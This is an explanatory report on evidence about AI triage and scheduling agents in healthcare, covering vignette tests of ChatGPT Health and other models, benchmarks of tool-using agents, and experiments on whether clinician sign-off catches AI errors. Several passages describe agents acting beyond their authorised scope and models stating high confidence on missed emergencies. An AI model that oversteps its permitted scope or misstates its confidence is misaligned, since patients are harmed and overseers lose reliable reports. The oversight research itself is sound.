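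*Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to a 2026 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, explains the reference dispositions for 39 scenarios on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. One patient is a 62-year-old man who has felt chest pressure for a week when he walks uphill, but never at rest. Under the guidelines, he should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ongoing pain would point to the emergency pathway instead, so the disposition for a caller whose chest has felt tight since the morning may depend on whether anyone asks if the tightness goes away when he sits down.

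Some scenarios have two acceptable answers. For example, a patient whose arm has gone numb twice in a week may have had small warning strokes, and either of the top two triage levels is defensible, depending on whether a specialist clinic can see the patient within a day. Clinicians also disagree. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026), 50 clinicians rated psychiatric vignettes on a similar scale, and two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. Some of what a test counts as software error is therefore disagreement about the right answer.

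### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published an independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool for health questions, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, a month after the tool launched. The team wrote 60 vignettes across 21 specialties, and three physicians set the reference triage level for each, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the researchers work. They ran each vignette in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race, access to insurance, and whether someone in the story played down the symptoms.

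*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reported that the tool did well on the two middle triage levels but under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that needed only home care. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool never sent a patient without an emergency to the emergency room, but often told people who needed rest to take steps such as scheduling a doctor's appointment.

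The 51.6% figure rests on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found in the released data that only four of the 60 vignettes had "emergency department now" as their sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The tool responded to 16 versions of each, giving 64 responses. Of these, 33 recommended less urgent care than was needed, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. In one asthma scenario, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Mount Sinai notes that the tool handled textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well, but those cases don't seem to be among the 60. The figure therefore shows a serious weakness on one kind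 of case and is not an estimate of how many emergencies the tool would miss in real use.

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single assessment of one message, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. The objection is partly reasonable, but follow-up questions help only if the tool generates them. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued in the paper that a tool that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that patients give.

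### Retests on other models

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same 60 vignettes through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts constant and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The original prompt made the tool choose a letter from A to D and barred it from asking questions.

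| Wording and answer form | Acceptable dispositions, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Every under-triaged response among the patient-style free answers was one level too low. A typical answer told the patient to be seen today and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high, and the scorers classified that as "24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the measured failure comes from forcing conditional advice into one category. The physician who audited a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

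That is reassuring about a chatbot whose user reads the whole answer, but less so about an agent that books appointments, because the agent has to compress the advice in the same way to choose a slot. If the software converts "Be seen today, or go now if it gets worse" to "24 to 48 hours", the patient gets an appointment the next afternoon. A hospital would learn more by scoring the appointment the agent makes than by scoring the advice it writes.

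Other tests found lower rates of missed emergencies, though on different cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 112 psychiatric vignettes to 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23 cases they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and their written reasons often cited the absence of a classic warning sign, such as active suicidal intent. Nearly all the other errors were over-triage. When the correct recommendation was assessment within a week, the chatbots gave it 19.6% of the time and usually chose something more urgent.

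Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies in the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. The rate was 25% when the prompt gave only symptoms, which is normally all a phone agent will have, and zero when the prompt included objective data such as test results.

Newer models still differ considerably in how often they under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on respiratory scenarios, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the high-risk scenarios the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, but each is based on only 50 responses.

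Models differ partly because they use different thresholds for calling a case an emergency. The 15 psychiatric chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency, but those that missed fewer emergencies also raised more false alarms. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's cut-offs using one set of messages, accuracy improved on a new set describing the same cases, with no loss of sensitivity. A hospital could therefore adjust an agent's caution itself to some extent, and clinicians would have to decide how many unnecessary urgent visits to accept for each emergency caught.

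None of these retests used ChatGPT Health. In July 2026, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*), so the product has changed since Ramaswamy's team tested it.

### Urgency ratings in the emergency department

Many emergency departments rate arriving patients on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate lifesaving treatment) to 5 (least urgent). The first tests of ChatGPT on this task were small. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a scoping review, includes one from 2023 with 50 scenarios and one from 2024 with 30 cases. ChatGPT did poorly at assigning the exact level in both.

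*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared a software tool's ratings with the reference levels for 10,030 cases from a database of real hospital records. One version of the tool was a language model with a prompt, and the other added triage rules to the prompt.

| Result | Prompt alone | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
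| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated too low | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Consistency over 20 runs (40 separate cases) | 85% | 100% |

The most urgent patients fared worst with both versions. With the prompt alone, almost all errors for these patients were by one level, which still puts a patient near the front of the queue. The version with rules rated 45% of level 1 patients at level 3 or below. It also gave each patient the same rating every time, even when it was wrong. The test covered only one set of rules, so it doesn't show that rules make triage worse in general.

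Few tests include a human baseline. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares triage ratings by nurses and two models with physicians' ratings of about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' rating for 76.1% of the children, nurses for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The gap between the two models was larger than the gap between either model and the nurses. The physicians' ratings are themselves opinions, so these figures measure agreement with physicians rather than accuracy.

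### When members of the public ask the questions

A vignette test leaves out the patient, who has to decide what to tell the software and what to do with the answer. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 online participants in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it were their own, tried to identify the likely condition, and chose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a language model, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own judgment.

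Doctors helped write the trial's ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The three models tested, including GPT-4o, performed well when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but participants who used the models made no better choices than the control group.

Bean and colleagues found three reasons: participants often didn't know which details the model needed, small changes in a question's wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that people couldn't tell apart. The participants weren't ill, so a frightened person might behave differently, though not necessarily better.

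OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The reply is fair for inconsistent answers, which a better model could fix on its own. It is weaker for missing details, because a patient who doesn't know that pain at rest matters won't mention it unless the model asks.

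### Asking before advising

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested in *CARE-Bench* whether newer models ask for more information when they need it. They built 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' written questions, and revealed each case in up to three steps. Each step had one of four correct responses: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. For example, if a user writes only that they feel dizzy and wonders what to do, the model should ask for more information.

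The 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly failed to ask first in cases where they should have. They asked in 19.0% of these cases without instructions and in 33.5% when the prompt told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit straight away. That mistake would be easy to overlook on a scheduling line, because the caller would still get the appointment they wanted.

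With the same short prompt, average accuracy on the publicly released cases rose from 58.4% across all steps to 73.9% at the last step, when the models had everything the patient would reveal. This supports OpenAI's view that a full conversation gives better results, and shows that the software is less accurate when it advises too early.

The models differed widely in how they traded missed urgent cases against unnecessary escalations. GPT-5.5 with the prompt missed 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly escalated 16.5% of the others, close to the rates of the hypothetical agent in the 10,000-call example. Gemini Pro missed 37.3% and wrongly escalated only 6.0%. On those 10,000 calls, Gemini Pro would miss about 75 emergencies, compared with about 20 for GPT-5.5, but it would send roughly 1,000 fewer people for urgent care they didn't need. These conversions are rough because the benchmark counts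 same-day care as urgent and its cases aren't a sample of real calls.

The benchmark has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified every model's answer as one of the four moves. One human reviewer agreed with 95% of a sample of its classifications and another with 85%. A limit on answer length may have cut off long answers before they reached a recommendation. The failure to ask is probably too large for these problems to explain.

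### Agents with tools and patient records

The tests so far concern advice, but a scheduling agent also takes actions, such as managing appointments. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens on a clinic's booking line. The researchers work at Amazon, whose cloud business sells such agents. The agent converses with a simulated patient who has a realistic health record, and it can use 15 tools to manage appointments, prescriptions, telehealth visits and patient profiles. A panel of language models then scores the conversation against 102 criteria. Licensed clinicians also scored some of the conversations, and their scores were close to the panel's in 79% to 93% of cases.

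The researchers describe two hypothetical agents that receive the same request. One books the appointment correctly without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks, notices a risky combination of medicines and arranges an urgent telehealth visit. Both use their tools without error, so they would score the same on a test that only checked bookings.

In a test of ten models on 1,200 scenarios, the models differed most in triage quality, with pass rates ranging from 32% to 88%. Agents often carried out administrative requests without any clinical screening. An agent would make this error if it booked a man with chest tightness for an appointment in twelve days without first asking about his symptoms. The leading models failed on clinical safety and correct tool use 1% to 3% of the time, so their remaining weakness is mostly in triage.

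A low failure rate can still affect many people. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), the developer of the Polaris agent reports that patients mention a symptom in 2.74% of its scheduling calls, or 274 of every 10,000. If an agent mishandled 12% of those 274 calls, it would fail about 33 callers.

The benchmark also rewards behavior that some hospitals forbid. An agent scores well on triage if it asks about severity and works out the level of care, but an agent authorized only to book appointments should leave both to staff. A high triage score is therefore not evidence that an agent respects its scope limits.

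A related study, *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), tested how well agents follow long written policies. It gave agents a simulation of 20 healthcare applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The 75 tasks covered requests for insurance approval, insurers' reviews of those requests, and care management, which includes contacting patients. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of the tasks. No setup completed as many as 20% of the tasks on all three attempts.

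These tasks take a person 21 steps on average, far more than booking a visit, and none of them is triage. Developers have also released stronger models since the spring test. The result is still a reason for caution about protocols, because agents given the complete rules didn't always apply them.

### Declining and escalating

In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), Goodman and Morgan, two safety researchers at the University of Maryland, explain why escalation matters so much for agents. A doctor sees every case when software only advises, but sees only the cases an agent passes on when it works alone. The safeguard then depends on the agent recognizing when a case is beyond its abilities, and Goodman and Morgan argue that AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams.

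Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to state their confidence in each disposition. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule that transferred callers whenever the agent reported low confidence would not have caught any of them.

Automatic triggers can fail too. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show users at high risk of suicide an alert directing them to a crisis line. Mount Sinai reports that the alert appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for people who described how they would hurt themselves. CareConnect's triggers, which use fixed word patterns, did better in its safety test, but the same developers designed both the agent and the test.

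Developers can also train a model to escalate. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes simulated consultations for AMIE, Google's medical conversation system. The scoring deducts three points for under-triage or a missed warning sign and two for skipping a mandatory screening question. None of the eight listed safety penalties is for over-triage, so they would push a model towards sending too many people for urgent care unless another part of the score balances them.

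Few published tests measure whether an agent declines a case because it is out of scope, and many make declining impossible. The ChatGPT Health test required a disposition every time, and CARE-Bench has no category for handing the patient to a human. A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could give an agent a protocol for otherwise healthy adults, then have simulated callers mention halfway through that they are pregnant, calling about a child or undergoing chemotherapy. They would count how often the agent stopped and transferred the call with the details it had gathered, and how often it transferred callers the protocol did cover.

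### What written cases leave out

Test vignettes are clearer and more complete than what patients tell a triage agent. The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to choose the right level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT Health vignettes give exact durations and numbered inhaler doses, so their writers had already done much of the triage. A caller may offer one sentence and answer the next question with "fine, thanks". *When Patients Cut In* (2026) tests agents with more realistic simulated patients, who interrupt and may be instructed to withhold each symptom until the agent asks about it specifically.

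Most of these tests also ran entirely in text. A nurse on the phone can hear that a caller is too breathless to finish a sentence, but a transcript may lose that. Speech recognition may also mistranscribe callers with a strong accent or a bad line, and even the best triage model would then be working from the wrong words, such as "chess" for "chest". Text tests can't measure how often these errors occur or which callers they affect.

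Vignettes nearly always describe a first contact. When someone calls for the third time in a day because a child is no better, the repeated calls themselves give a nurse a reason to worry. An agent that treats each call as new could give a reasonable disposition each time and still miss that the child is getting worse.

The tests also compare software with clinicians' opinions, not with what later happened to patients. Even the 10,030 hospital cases had reference urgency levels that could have been wrong. To find out whether missed emergencies lead to harm, researchers would have to follow callers for days afterwards, including those the agent told to wait. At the rates in the example, a clinic would have to follow all 10,000 callers to find 20 missed emergencies.

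## Experiments on whether clinician sign-off catches errors

Sign-off protects patients only if the reviewing clinician notices the agent's mistakes. Most experiments on this involve diagnosis, scans or written drafts, and few involve triage, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a nurse approving dispositions.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE study

The closest test of sign-off on an agent's proposals is *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's medical conversation system that takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. It may not diagnose the patient or recommend treatment, tests or referrals tailored to them. A doctor later reviews the case and decides what the patient hears.

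The software has three parts. The first takes a general history, asks questions that narrow down the possible diagnoses, and reads back a summary for the patient to correct. The second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, up to three times. After the conversation, the third writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing doctor sees the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen, edits the note or draft if necessary, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

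Actors played 60 invented cases by text chat, each once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups had 20 members each and worked under the same ban on giving advice. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. A separate panel of 19 doctors then rated the results.

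| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (automated scoring) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

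g-AMIE breached the ban in 10% of consultations by the looser measure. One borderline case was a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log. Only one rater judged each consultation, and raters sometimes disagree on such judgments. Three raters who labeled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed 80% of the time.

Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than cases handled by humans, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Reviewing a g-AMIE case still took them about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full consultation by text.

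The reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made them worse in 13. Edits to the early-career doctors' notes, which had more to correct, improved the diagnoses in 12 of 60 cases. The rating panel found that reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. But reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented and often added an escalation to more urgent care.

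Vedadi and colleagues note that the reviewers had no training in this task, and that reviewers and raters may have disagreed about what a good note contains. They also warn against treating the results as a fair comparison of AI and clinicians, since the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way. The study included no planted errors, so it can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, but it does show that a reviewer can make a good proposal worse.

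A phone line would also need an exception to the ban. Telling the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance seems to count as individual advice, and he can't wait for a doctor to open his case.

### What clinicians change in drafted messages and notes

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages carry a risk similar to under-triage. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, physicians considered 58.3% of GPT-4's drafts fit to send without editing. But 7.1% could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could have posed a risk of death, most often because the draft didn't urgently tell the patient to seek immediate care. The replies physicians edited were still closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies physicians wrote themselves. This is harmless when the draft is sound, but it suggests that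 reviewers mostly keep to the draft they are given.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated error checker to examine which drafts clinicians chose to use. The drafts they used had 60% fewer errors (0.27 per draft, against 0.69), so clinicians were filtering out bad drafts. But a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used were subtle, including missed escalations. A busy clinician has to think of something that neither the patient nor the draft has mentioned to catch a missed escalation.

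In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI model what to change took less effort than editing its draft by hand, but introduced errors.

Review seems to work better for clinical notes. *For the record*, which reviews AI tools for clinical documentation, reports that checking notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

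A doctor who treated the patient knows whether there was a splint, but a nurse who approves a triage agent's disposition wasn't on the call and knows only what the agent recorded. If the agent never asked whether the caller's chest tightness goes away at rest, the nurse may see nothing obviously wrong in the summary.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias directly by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically, and about 70% consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians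 Wrong*.

Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases. The 14-point gap is an average over all six. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 29 points.

A larger study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), found a similar effect on treatment. It tested 259 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. On conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they saw the AI's wrong predictions, with more errors in both directions.

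*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the most extreme figures. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would tolerate far fewer errors in a real product, and readers might have behaved differently with a system they used every day.

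Two pathology studies reported much lower rates of harm, but their percentages are based on all cases, including the many in which the AI was right, so they aren't comparable with the mammography figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts dropped a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix 29 wrong judgments. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong advice caused harm in 0.2% of AI-assisted readings, and the AI improved accuracy overall. The studies still show that people can be quite vulnerable to wrong advice and do better with AI than without it, if the advice is usually right.

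Showing the reviewer the agent's reasons may not help much. In an Ohio State University study (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*), nurses with AI support rated their concern for patients from 0 to 10. The algorithm's recommendation strongly influenced their ratings, but explanations had very little effect. This casts some doubt on the fourth of FDA's criteria for decision support, which depends on clinicians checking the reasons.

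The reviewer may also be less accurate than the agent. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor with chest pain. The published version, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, reports that only 12% initially made the correct choice, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose a return visit in a week. Many of the gains in accuracy after the physicians saw GPT-4's advice were on this question. If an agent had proposed sending that patient to the emergency department, most of these physicians might have been tempted to change the plan to less urgent care.

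### What review catches in 1,000 dispositions

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 dispositions and 40 are wrong. That is fairly optimistic, because *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, before counting over-triage. If a nurse checks every disposition before the patient hears it and catches 60% of the wrong ones (an assumed figure), she stops 24 and lets 16 through.

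If the clinic instead reviews a random 5% afterwards, the nurse reads 50 dispositions. On average, the sample contains two of the 40 wrong ones, and about one sample in eight contains none. Even if she spots both errors, the two patients have already acted on the advice, and nobody has reviewed the other 38.

Sign-off costs more time. At one minute per disposition, checking all 1,000 takes nearly 17 hours, or about 42 minutes for each error caught.

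The calculation also leaves out correct dispositions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, as the doctors in the g-AMIE study sometimes did with diagnoses. If the nurse wrongly changes 2.5% of the 960 correct dispositions, she adds 24 errors, as many as she caught. The effect on safety depends on the direction of the changes, because sending 24 people to a doctor unnecessarily does much less harm than telling 24 people with urgent symptoms to wait.

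### How workload and rarer errors affect the catch rate

The catch rate probably isn't fixed. The next table changes the assumptions to see which ones matter most.

| Situation | Wrong dispositions | Catch rate | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dispositions, 4% wrong | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| Same, with a rushed reviewer | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| Better agent, 1% wrong | 10 | 60% | 4 |
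| Better agent, less attentive reviewer | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 3,000 dispositions, 2% wrong | 60 | 60% | 24 |
| Same, with a rushed reviewer | 60 | 40% | 36 |

For the same number of calls, a better agent is safer even if its reviewer pays less attention. But harm can rise if a clinic gives the better agent more calls without adding reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument about approvals in general, with an example in which applications triple, the error rate halves, and harmful approvals rise by half.

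Some evidence suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, though it doesn't come from clinicians reviewing an agent. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped extra cancer cases into the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, where cancer appeared in about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in this setting than in a laboratory set with many more cancers. A nurse looking for one bad disposition in a hundred faces a similar problem, although she is checking an agent's conclusion instead of searching an image.

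People also trust the software more when its stated accuracy is higher. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates. As the AI's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, their agreement with it rose from about 75% to 82%. Tajima estimates error as reliance multiplied by the AI's failure rate. With those figures, the estimated error falls from 30% (0.75 × 0.40) to about 4% (0.82 × 0.05). In this simple model, the gain in accuracy far outweighs the extra trust. But the participants were not nurses, and the model assumes that a reviewer who rejects the AI's advice is always right.

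The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists adopted wrong advice about as often under time pressure as without it, around 7% of the time, but their errors were larger. In triage, a larger error might mean sending a patient home instead of booking a next-day visit.

A reviewer's attention can also vary within a session. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which isn't about healthcare, studied people supervising an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Right after the agent had failed visibly, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These small samples suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the result, so asking nurses whether they are checking properly may reveal little.

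None of these experiments gave nurses a growing queue of a triage agent's dispositions and measured how many errors they caught. The lower catch rates in the table are therefore plausible guesses.

### The argument over universal sign-off

The ethical case for requiring a clinician's approval every time is that someone qualified should make the decision and answer for it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". Requiring approval also fits licensing law in the United States.

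Universal review also has a practical advantage because it doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own errors, which the psychiatric chatbots in Weilnhammer's test did not do. A reviewer who catches only some errors still protects the patients those errors would have affected, and 7.1% of drafted replies were risky, which is too many to send unread.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, but argues that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. In records from daily use reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed nothing in 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes. This is consistent with rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, because some of those notes may have needed no changes and an edit count can't show whether anyone read them.

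Review also takes time that the agent was supposed to save. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, but that reviewing them may offset this saving. In live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent.

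In triage, waiting for sign-off can be dangerous. If a nurse can approve 60 dispositions an hour and 80 callers arrive, 20 are still waiting when the hour ends, and one of them may have chest tightness. NHS 111 avoids this delay by letting its software send an ambulance for the most urgent symptoms before a clinician reviews the call. The danger of delay weakens the case for sign-off on emergency dispositions, but not on those that tell a patient to wait, because a caller told to see a doctor next week loses little if a nurse takes ten minutes to confirm it.

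### Alternatives to reviewing everything

One alternative is to send clinicians only the agent's low-confidence cases. Jabbour and colleagues tested a best-case version of this. Their system had access to the correct diagnoses, so it could withhold every wrong prediction and show "the model defers to you" instead. Treatment accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, still below the 62% that clinicians achieved alone, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

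Deferral also changed the kind of error clinicians made. They failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time when working alone and 42% of the time when the AI deferred. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and only 2 points among those who had, but the latter group also included more physicians and more older clinicians. A nurse might similarly underrate a case that a triage agent hands over without a rating. A real agent would also have to identify which cases are doubtful, which is harder in practice than it was in the experiment.

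Reviewing a share of the unflagged cases as well would reduce dependence on the AI's flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, the combined method brought 27 jurisdictions to their target, compared with 21 for reviewing flagged cases alone, because the AI could not detect some types of error.

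A second automated check had good results in one trial with physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The light would also show green for any error that all the models share, which might include booking a visit without asking about symptoms.

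Random audits can't protect patients whose cases aren't sampled, so their main use is to measure the error rate, and small samples measure it imprecisely. If an agent's error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, a sample of 50 cases would contain an average of four errors instead of two. But even if the rate stayed at 4%, about one sample in seven would contain four or more errors. Utah's monthly samples have the same problem when volumes are low.

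A clinic could also audit its reviewers by adding dispositions it knows to be wrong to a nurse's queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching any patient, and counting how many she stops. In the cancer experiment, researchers similarly added cases to radiologists' normal work, and the radiologists never reported noticing. The audit would replace the assumed 60% with a figure measured on the clinic's own staff. Telling the nurse promptly about each miss might also make her more careful, at least for the next few calls.

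## How hospitals limit these agents, and what deployments report

Licensing and device law leave many everyday questions to hospitals, such as whether an agent may book an appointment for a caller who has just mentioned a symptom. A hospital answers these questions in a written policy, which it then has to translate into software settings. The settings can easily diverge from the policy because they mostly describe tasks rather than the decisions the policy covers.

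### What accreditation guidance asks for

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, the guidance covers scheduling and patient communication tools. A hospital that follows the guidance therefore has to include booking agents in its AI policy, even if it classifies them as office software.

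Joint Commission and CHAI call their guidance initial and high-level. The commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists governance structures, monitoring dashboards, ways to report incidents, and documentation as requirements for compliance. Hospitals already have similar arrangements for other safety risks, but compliance would still require substantial new spending, according to the commentary. That could be a problem for small hospitals, which can buy the same phone agent as a large health system but have fewer people to monitor it.

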